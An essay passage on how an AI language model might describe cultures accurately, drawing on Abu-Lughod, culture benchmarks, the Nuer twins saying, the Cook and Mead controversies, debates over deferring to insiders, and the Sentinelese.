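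Abu-Lughod proposed "ethnographies of the particular". She suggested describing how one Bedouin man and his three wives, whom she had known for a decade, lived with polygyny, including what they remembered and quarrelled about, rather than writing that a people practises it. Readers would then see people who, like themselves, make difficult decisions and try to look good, and would be less likely to imagine them obeying the rules of a culture.

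A model can build an answer around a particular person only if a record of that person survives. Evans-Pritchard recorded a man whose relatives thought he sacrificed too many cattle, so a model could use him in an answer about sacrifice. The line about twins is usually quoted without naming the speaker, and for many little-documented peoples, the notebooks that might identify a speaker are in an archive or lost. Details can also expose someone, which is why Simpson left the family details out of her account of Kahnawake.

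The main reply to Abu-Lughod is that people need generalisations to compare and to act. Stewart could not have compared ideas about twins around the world without statements about whole peoples. A nurse in Omaha has perhaps an hour to learn what a Nuer family might want after one of their newborn twins dies. A rough idea of what Nuer families often do, and a question to ask this family, would help her more than the story of one family in 1936.

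The German anthropologist Christoph Brumann defended the idea of culture along these lines in "Writing for Culture" (1999). He imagined a table with a row for each person and a column for each habit or idea. A culture is an area of the table where many people share many entries, even if no two rows are identical, and the observer decides where to draw its edge. On this account, a general statement about a culture needn't imply that everyone in it is the same. Abu-Lughod herself referred to some of the old generalisations in the chapter titles of *Writing Women's Worlds* (1993), such as "Polygyny" and "Honor and Shame". The chapters tell the stories of particular Bedouin women, which challenge those generalisations only for a reader who knows what anthropologists usually meant by the titles.

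Brumann's reply works well for statements that include a quantity. "About a third of the households we visited did this" is general, but nobody will take it to describe every household. His reply works less well for generic statements, which omit the information in his table. Adding a number also doesn't resolve Abu-Lughod's complaint about tone, since people described in a survey may object to its tone too.

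### One answer per country

Researchers often test models' cultural knowledge in ways that reward generics. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 benchmarks in light of anthropologists' criticisms, including Abu-Lughod's, and criticized many of the benchmarks for treating culture as a list of fixed facts or uniform values. SeaExam, for example, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and some test items begin with phrases like "In Chinese culture".

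The faults are less widespread than the general complaint suggests. The summary table marks only six of its 21 entries for treating countries as cultures, and six for assuming that people agree. (One entry, CoCo-LM, is a method for training language models.) But twenty entries draw on sources such as Reddit or Wikipedia that over-represent Western, urban and well-connected people, and sixteen let a few annotators stand for a whole group.

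These choices affect the answers models learn to give if developers train or select them for high scores. If the answer key has one entry for each country, a model that replies "it depends on the family" is marked wrong. AlKhamissi and colleagues want benchmarks to record disagreement as information. For instance, an answer key could record that six of ten respondents gave one answer and four gave another, and reserve full marks for a model that reported both. This would be practical for Thailand, but finding even ten respondents for every question might be too difficult among a people of a few thousand.

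### From seven words to twenty-seven

A model can make a general statement more specific by adding a date, a place, a quantity and a known disagreement. The table adds them one at a time to the sentence about twins.

| Addition | Sentence | Words | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The Nuer believe that twins are birds. | 7 | Unclear |
| Date | In the 1930s, the Nuer believed that twins were birds. | 10 | When the observer was there |
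| Place | In the 1930s, the Nuer in what is now South Sudan believed that twins were birds. | 16 | Where the observer worked |
| Quantity | In the 1930s, at least some Nuer in what is now South Sudan believed that twins were birds. | 18 | More than one speaker |
| Disagreement | In the 1930s, at least some Nuer in what is now South Sudan said that twins were birds, though scholars disagree about how literally they meant it. | 27 | Knowledge of the later literature |

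The date adds the most for its length. It takes three words, Evans-Pritchard supplies it, and it puts the verb in the past tense. The place takes six words and adds little here, because few readers could name a Nuer district, and a narrower place would require knowing which camp he was in when he heard the saying. The place would matter much more for a custom that differed between eastern and western Nuer, or between Nuer in South Sudan and in Nebraska.

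Stating the quantity takes only a word or two, but it is hard to support. "Most Nuer" would require someone to have asked a fair sample of them in the 1930s, and nobody did. Even then, "most" might not help, because Rhodes and colleagues report that adults often remember statements with "most" or "many" as generics. They don't do this with "some", which is also the only quantity the evidence supports. But "some" can suggest a minority when every adult in the camp may have said it, so the sentence should say "at least some".

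Mentioning the disagreement adds nine words and changes the verb. Scholars have argued for decades about what the Nuer meant by saying that twins are birds. Raymond Firth, for example, discussed it in his 1966 article "Twins, Birds and Vegetables". A model that reports this dispute can't also assert that the Nuer "believed" the saying, so "believed" becomes "said". A disagreement among Nuer people would be more informative, but the familiar retellings don't mention one.

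The final sentence is nearly four times as long as the original, and a page of such sentences would be tiresome. In a longer answer, each sentence needs much less qualification, because an opening such as "This describes Nuer life in South Sudan in the 1930s" can give the time and place for everything after it. The model can then specify quantities and disagreements where a wrong impression would matter, as it would to the nurse, and leave "they kept cattle" unqualified.

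## Who counts as an insider, and what if insiders disagree?

The sentence "at least some Nuer said that twins were birds" doesn't specify which Nuer. This matters most for the third view, because a model that defers to insiders must be able to identify them, and their accounts must be better than outsiders' often enough to justify the extra weight.

### One person, many groups

In the late 1960s some Black American scholars argued that only Black social scientists could properly understand Black life. Merton (1972), in *Insiders and Outsiders*, treated this as the model for similar claims about sex, age, religion and nationality. He also described the opposite claim, that outsiders see a group more clearly because they are detached from it. He rejected both because each assumes that membership in one group determines what a person can know, when everyone belongs to many groups at once. If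 only a Nuer can understand the Nuer, then by the same reasoning only a Nuer woman can understand Nuer women, and so on for ever narrower groups.

There is no obvious place to stop dividing a people into smaller groups. If each division splits them in two, such as women and men, or Christians and others, twenty-one divisions produce 2<sup>21</sup>, or about 2.1 million, combinations. That is roughly one for every living Nuer, so each Nuer could speak only about himself or herself.

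This defeats the claim that only insiders can know a culture, but few defenders of the third view need that claim. Standpoint theorists, for example, say only that some things are easier to find out from some positions. Someone who belongs to most of the same groups as a woman probably does know more about her life than someone who belongs to none of them. But it is hard to know which group matters. A Nuer midwife might know more about the burial of infant twins than a Nuer economist does, and so might a Dinka midwife who had worked in Nuer villages.

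The membership that matters can also change from one conversation to the next, as Kirin Narayan found in her fieldwork (*How Native Is a "Native" Anthropologist?*, 1993). She grew up in Bombay with an Indian father and a German-American mother. When she studied women's songs in the Himalayan foothills, villagers sometimes introduced her as a local, because her mother had settled nearby, and sometimes as a visitor from Bombay. At weddings, where a foreign guest added prestige, they said she had come all the way from America. In Nasik, her father's home town, she felt ashamed when she interviewed a thoughtful barber, because her class had given her opportunities he could never have had.

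Her mixed parentage might explain some of this, so Narayan compared her experience with that of M. N. Srinivas, one of India's most respected anthropologists. In the foreword to Srinivas's 1952 book on the Coorgs of southern India, his teacher Radcliffe-Brown wrote that Srinivas understood Indian ways of thought as few Europeans could. But Srinivas was a Brahman from the city, and when he went from Oxford to live in a village called Rampura, the headman told him off for shaving after his ritual bath instead of before it. The villagers liked him but treated him as a guest and kept their scandals over sex, money and vendettas from him, though a reader in London could easily have taken him for the voice of the Indian village.

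Narayan therefore wanted anthropologists to stop sorting each other into natives and foreigners, and to ask what relationship each one had with the people they described. Long acquaintance matters to that relationship. Paul Stoller, an American, returned to the Songhay of Niger for many years, and one of his teachers there told him that he would have to grow old with them to understand them. Being born in a country also doesn't guarantee first-hand knowledge of the groups who live there. Narayan learned much of what she knew about Indian villages and tribal groups by studying anthropology, so an Indian author's statement about such a group may come from an outsider's book.

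### Did Hawaiians take Captain Cook for a god?

James Cook anchored at Kealakekua Bay, on the island of Hawai‘i, in January 1779, during the Makahiki, a festival of the god Lono. Priests wrapped him in red cloth, led him through a temple ceremony and announced him as Lono, and ordinary people prostrated themselves. He left in early February, but a damaged mast forced him back on the 11th. Three days later he tried to take the king, Kalani‘ōpu‘u, hostage to get back a stolen boat, and Hawaiians killed him on the shore.

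The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that the Hawaiians had received Captain Cook as the god Lono returning in his proper season. Cook later came back at a time that didn't fit the ritual calendar, and Sahlins interpreted his death as a sequel to Lono's festival. Gananath Obeyesekere, a Sri Lankan anthropologist at Princeton, replied in *The Apotheosis of Captain Cook* (1992) that Europeans had made Cook a god. He argued that stories of natives worshipping white explorers went back to Columbus and Cortés and flattered the conquerors. In his view, the Hawaiians were as practical as anyone else and had treated Cook as a chief who bore the name Lono.

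Obeyesekere also thought that coming from a country only recently free of colonial rule helped him understand what Hawaiians had gone through. A review in Times Higher Education readily agreed, saying that as a Sri Lankan he could see the absurdity of many of Sahlins's hypotheses. Sahlins answered in *How "Natives" Think* (1995) that Obeyesekere had replaced the evidence about Hawaiians with a general notion of how natives think, and so removed Hawaiians from their own history. Sahlins had the better argument on this point. Sri Lankans and Hawaiians share neither a language nor a religion. They do share a history of foreign rule, but nobody had yet colonised Hawai‘i when Cook arrived.

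In *Cook, Lono, Obeyesekere, and Sahlins*, Borofsky (1997) checked both scholars' claims against the published journals of the voyage and found serious problems in Obeyesekere's book. Both sides agreed, for instance, that the British never reported other Polynesians taking Cook for a god, which is odd if the British habitually invented such stories. Obeyesekere had also called one crew member's journal unreliable and then relied on the published version, which he considered worse. Yet most of the 29 reviews Borofsky read were favourable, and few mentioned such contradictions. He suspected that most reviewers did not know the documents and had trusted the book because its argument fitted what scholars then thought about colonialism.

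Borofsky also doubted that "the Hawaiians" held a single view. Commoners prostrated themselves before Cook, but chiefs did not, and some exchanged gifts with him more or less as equals. The priests of Lono fed the British throughout and returned part of Cook's body after his death, while the war chiefs pursued their own interests. The priests had the best claim to say who Lono was, and their influence was probably at its height during his festival. The two sides' answers are also closer than they sound in English, because Hawaiians could attribute divine qualities to a chief of high descent. A model that says "the Hawaiians took Cook for a god" attributes the priests' position to all Hawaiians and uses an English word, "god", that fits the Hawaiian idea badly.

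Hawaiian scholars did not settle the matter either. Lilikalā Kame‘eleihiwa, a Hawaiian historian who called anthropology the "white man's pseudoscience", generally sided with Obeyesekere but agreed with Sahlins on some key details. Her opinion of Sahlins had fallen in 1992, when he and the archaeologist Patrick Kirch published a history that blamed Hawaiian chiefs as well as foreigners for the poverty of commoners. The Hawaiian artist and historian Herb Kawainui Kane suggested that Sahlins should have called his book *How Anthropologists Think*. Kane also pointed out that Polynesian languages had no equivalents for "god", "divine" or "religion". A point about language is the most useful kind of insider contribution to an argument about 1779, because anyone who studies the languages can check it.

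The older Hawaiian accounts raise a different problem. David Malo and Samuel Kamakau, who wrote about the old religion in the nineteenth century, were both Christians educated by American missionaries. A group of anthropologists in Copenhagen argued that Malo and other mission students had shaped the standard story of Cook long after the event. In *Captain Cook at Hawaii*, Sahlins (1989) rejected this, and Borofsky thought his documentation largely refuted their argument. But in *How to Write a Cook Book*, Obeyesekere (1994) still saw good reason for suspicion. Kamakau wrote more than eighty years after Cook's visit. By then Hawaiians had lived through epidemics, political unification and the end of their traditional religion in 1819.

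Obeyesekere had studied a similar change in Sri Lanka, where Buddhists under pressure from Christian missions reshaped their religion into what he called "Protestant Buddhism". He thought it patronising to exempt native histories from the criticism that scholars apply to European ones. His background helped him ask a good question about Kamakau, but the answer depended on Hawaiian evidence. A model that puts Kamakau first because he was Hawaiian might be passing on a missionary's version of events, and calling him an insider would make that harder to notice.

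### What Samoans said about Margaret Mead

Margaret Mead went to American Samoa in 1925, aged 23, and studied girls in three villages on the island of Ta‘ū. In *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928), she argued that adolescence was easier there than in the United States, partly because many girls had love affairs before marriage without much fuss. Derek Freeman, a New Zealand-born anthropologist, attacked the book in 1983, five years after her death. He described a society that guarded girls' virginity, punished children harshly and had high rates of assault and rape. Freeman could claim to be a partial insider, since he had lived for several years in Western Samoa, where a family adopted him and he received a chiefly title.

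In 1987 Fa‘apua‘a Fa‘amū, a Samoan woman in her eighties who had been a friend of Mead's, seemed to settle the argument. She told a Samoan official on camera that she and another woman, both young at the time, had joked to Mead about spending their nights with boys, and that Mead hadn't realized they were joking. She later repeated this under oath, and Freeman based a second book on it, *The Fateful Hoaxing of Margaret Mead* (1999). The third view would seem to require a model to believe her, since she was an insider and had been there.

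Paul Shankman, an American anthropologist who had also worked in Samoa, reviewed the evidence in *The Trashing of Margaret Mead* (2009) and in a later article on the interviews. He found no evidence in Mead's field notes that Fa‘apua‘a was a source on adolescent girls' sexual behaviour. Mead relied on what she learned about the girls themselves, and recorded that about half of the 25 oldest had no sexual experience with men. Fa‘apua‘a was about Mead's own age and held the title of ceremonial virgin, so she was not typical of them. Her answers in the full interviews were also inconsistent, and Freeman did not publish the awkward ones.

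Shankman thought Mead had made Samoa sound freer than it was, and that Freeman had made it sound much stricter. Fa‘apua‘a's testimony is good evidence that she teased Mead, but poor evidence of what teenage girls on Ta‘ū did in 1926. By 1987 she was a devout 86-year-old who had been told what Mead's famous book said about Samoan girls, and she had strong reason to want to clear their names. That doesn't mean she lied, since many people describe their youth a little differently when they are old.

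Other Samoans disagreed with one another. Many had resented Mead's book for years because it seemed to call their mothers and grandmothers promiscuous, and Malopa‘upo Isaia, a Samoan chief, published a book attacking it in 1999. But Freeman's chapters on rape and violence offended Samoans too. The novelist Albert Wendt, who welcomed much of Freeman's criticism, distinguished Samoans' strict public morality from what they did in private. Mead's evidence had also come from Samoans, but they were teenage girls who talked to her in confidence and never published anything. A search for Samoan opinions on the controversy will therefore mostly find those of chiefs, scholars and writers.

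### Who gets into the room

In his 2020 essay *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò explained why deference to insiders tends to favour the more advantaged among them. A white journalist called Helen had offered him a story because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". Táíwò is Black, but he was also a professor who had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she wanted to write about. His parents had entered the United States under a law that favoured skilled workers, and their advantages helped him get into selective classes and then university. This background made his life unlike the lives in Helen's story, but it was also why he was on the phone with her. He noted that about 112,000 Nigerian-Americans have advanced degrees, while 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day.

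Táíwò calls the usual result "elite capture", in which a group's most advantaged members control what others do on its behalf. He accepts that deference often improves on what came before, and that the person deferred to may well know more than anyone else in the room. But he objects that deference does not change who is in the room. He prefers what residents did in Flint, Michigan, where officials insisted that contaminated water was safe. The residents needed a laboratory far more than deference to their experience, so they worked with scientists to test the water and proved the officials wrong.

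Philosophers who defend deference have a good reply, which is to narrow the claim. In *Why You Ought to Defer*, Savannah Pearlman and Elizabeth Williams argue for a duty to believe members of a marginalised group about their own experience of marginalisation, unless there is good reason to doubt them. A wealthy Black woman is an authority on the discrimination she has met in "the halls of power", but nobody should treat her as speaking for all Black people. When the people in the room are unrepresentative, Pearlman and Williams think listeners have a duty to seek out others. Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, extends the duty to philosophers, arguing that they should begin from trust and keep the discussion going. Tilton and Toole are less hopeful, because they think habitual deference stops members of dominant groups from learning to see things for themselves.

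The narrower claim is much easier to defend, but it covers less than the third view does. Kame‘eleihiwa is an authority on how it feels when foreigners tell her what her ancestors thought. But she is a historian offering evidence, as Sahlins was, when the question is what the priests at Kealakekua thought in 1779. The same limit applies to a Nuer woman born in Omaha who is asked about funerals in the 1930s, though her grandmother's stories would be evidence that Evans-Pritchard's readers have never had.

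Pearlman and Williams also distinguish believing somebody from acting on what they say. In their main example, a non-binary customer tells a café owner that the mermaid on the door of the all-gender toilet is offensive. The owner should take the sign down even if she doesn't yet understand why. A model could treat many requests about names and restrictions this way. If a member of a people says they dislike the name outsiders use, the model can easily use the one they prefer, and it doesn't need to establish first how many others agree. But some requests would harm other insiders. If a council asked a model not to mention people excluded by the council's membership rules, complying would help one side of a dispute silence the other.

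### The insiders a model can read

A language model can draw only on insiders who appear in its training text or in what it finds by searching. Nearly all of them can write, usually in a major language, and they are more likely than their neighbours to live in a city, to have emigrated or to hold office. A Nuer pastor in Nebraska or a politician in Juba is far more likely to appear in these sources than a girl who milks cows near the Sobat river. Wal Duany, the Nuer author easiest to find, wrote his dissertation at an American university. He is well placed to explain Nuer politics, but may have had little occasion to learn what midwives did when a twin died.

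Each kind of author has predictable blind spots. Emigrants may describe the country as it was when they left. Officials often want to show a united people with an attractive heritage, especially if they hope for tourists or are pursuing a land claim. In a land claim, they may also have to convince a court that a custom is old and unchanged, which gives them a reason to use the ethnographic present themselves. Governments everywhere do the same, but a large nation has newspapers and rival historians who object in print.

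Insider accounts may leave out the people a custom disadvantages. Narayan remembered that in her family's house in Nasik the girls ate after the boys, and that people often shouted at the servants. The head of such a household could write a truthful account of its hospitality and mention neither. If the women of a community dispute what its elders say about marriage, a model should present both as insider views, rather than treating the elders as the culture and the women as its critics. The women may be the only ones who know first-hand what the custom is like for a bride.

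So the model should label an insider source just as it labels an outsider one. "A Samoan chief wrote in 1999" is much more informative than "Samoans say". If the model has found only officials or emigrants, it should say so. Better labels won't add the people missing from the sources, so Táíwò's advice applies more to developers than to models. Developers could pay Nuer interviewers to record people in cattle camps as well as in Omaha, on terms those people had agreed to. That would improve the answer about twins more than any rule about whom to believe.

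### When insiders disagree

Some disagreements disappear when a model looks at what each person was describing. Two Nuer who give different accounts of a funeral may come from different districts or be thinking of different decades. In Samoa, people who spoke of strict virginity were often describing a public ideal, while people who spoke of secret lovers were describing conduct, so both can be right. A model that accepted only one account would repeat the mistake Mead and Freeman made from opposite sides.

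If insiders really do disagree, what the model should do depends on what they disagree about. When people report their own experience, the model can usually accept all the reports, since one woman's happy marriage doesn't refute another's unhappy one. When they disagree about what their community ought to do, as people in Kahnawake did about membership, the model can set out the positions and say who holds them, but it has no standing to choose between them. Evidence can settle disputes about past events. Borofsky suggested checking whether each argument is consistent, comparing its claims with other records, and starting from events that everyone accepts, such as the Lono priests' steady support for the British. A model can do all of this, and if one side has the stronger case, it should say so, regardless of how many insiders are on each side.

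Pearlman and Williams think that a consensus within the group is a good reason to doubt a member who contradicts it, and that when insiders disagree and seem equally trustworthy, a listener has no duty to defer to any one of them. That is sensible for people who can ask many members of the group. A model can only count texts, and it may mistake ten articles by one association's press officer for a consensus. It also shouldn't pick an insider because they agree with the account it already had, which for the Nuer would nearly always be Evans-Pritchard's.

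A model asked about Samoa could answer roughly like this: "In the 1920s Samoans publicly prized girls' virginity, especially in high-ranking families, though a fair number of girls had lovers in private. Margaret Mead, an American who studied girls on one island, made such affairs sound easier and more common than her own records suggest. Derek Freeman later made Samoa sound much stricter than it probably was. Many Samoans felt insulted by Mead, and some by Freeman. Most of the Samoans who published their views were educated adults writing decades later, and I know of no account by the girls themselves." This answer takes a position on the history, reports the Samoan objections without treating them as proof, and acknowledges that the girls' own accounts are missing.

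### When there is nobody to ask

The Sentinelese live on North Sentinel Island, in the Andaman Islands, and have published nothing. As far as anyone knows, nobody outside the island speaks their language. Outsiders named them "Sentinelese" and don't know what they call themselves. Indian law forbids visits, partly because the islanders probably have little immunity to common diseases. Estimates of their population range from a few dozen to a few hundred because officials have had to count from boats and aircraft.

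No ethnographer has ever lived with the Sentinelese, so a model has no firsthand ethnography to attribute claims to. The record consists of short encounters. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, carried off an elderly couple and four children to Port Blair. All of them fell ill, the couple died, and he sent the children back with presents. In 1991 some islanders waded out to take coconuts from an Indian party that included the anthropologist Madhumala Chattopadhyay. In 2018 islanders killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had landed illegally.

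A model can report these events with their dates, and describe what people have seen from a distance, such as bows, canoes and the use of metal from shipwrecks. It should not fill the gaps with the customs of the Onge or the Jarawa, who live on other islands in the group. Indian officials once brought Onge speakers to the shore, but the Onge could not understand what the Sentinelese were shouting. Even the common statement that the Sentinelese want to be left alone is an outsider's inference. It is a strong inference, because they have shot arrows at visitors for more than a century, and it is reason enough for a model to refuse to help anyone land there. But their acceptance of coconuts suggests that they have not always felt the same about every visitor.

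For most other questions, the model should abstain, and it can do so with great confidence. If a user asks what the Sentinelese believe about twins, the accurate answer is that nobody outside the island knows.
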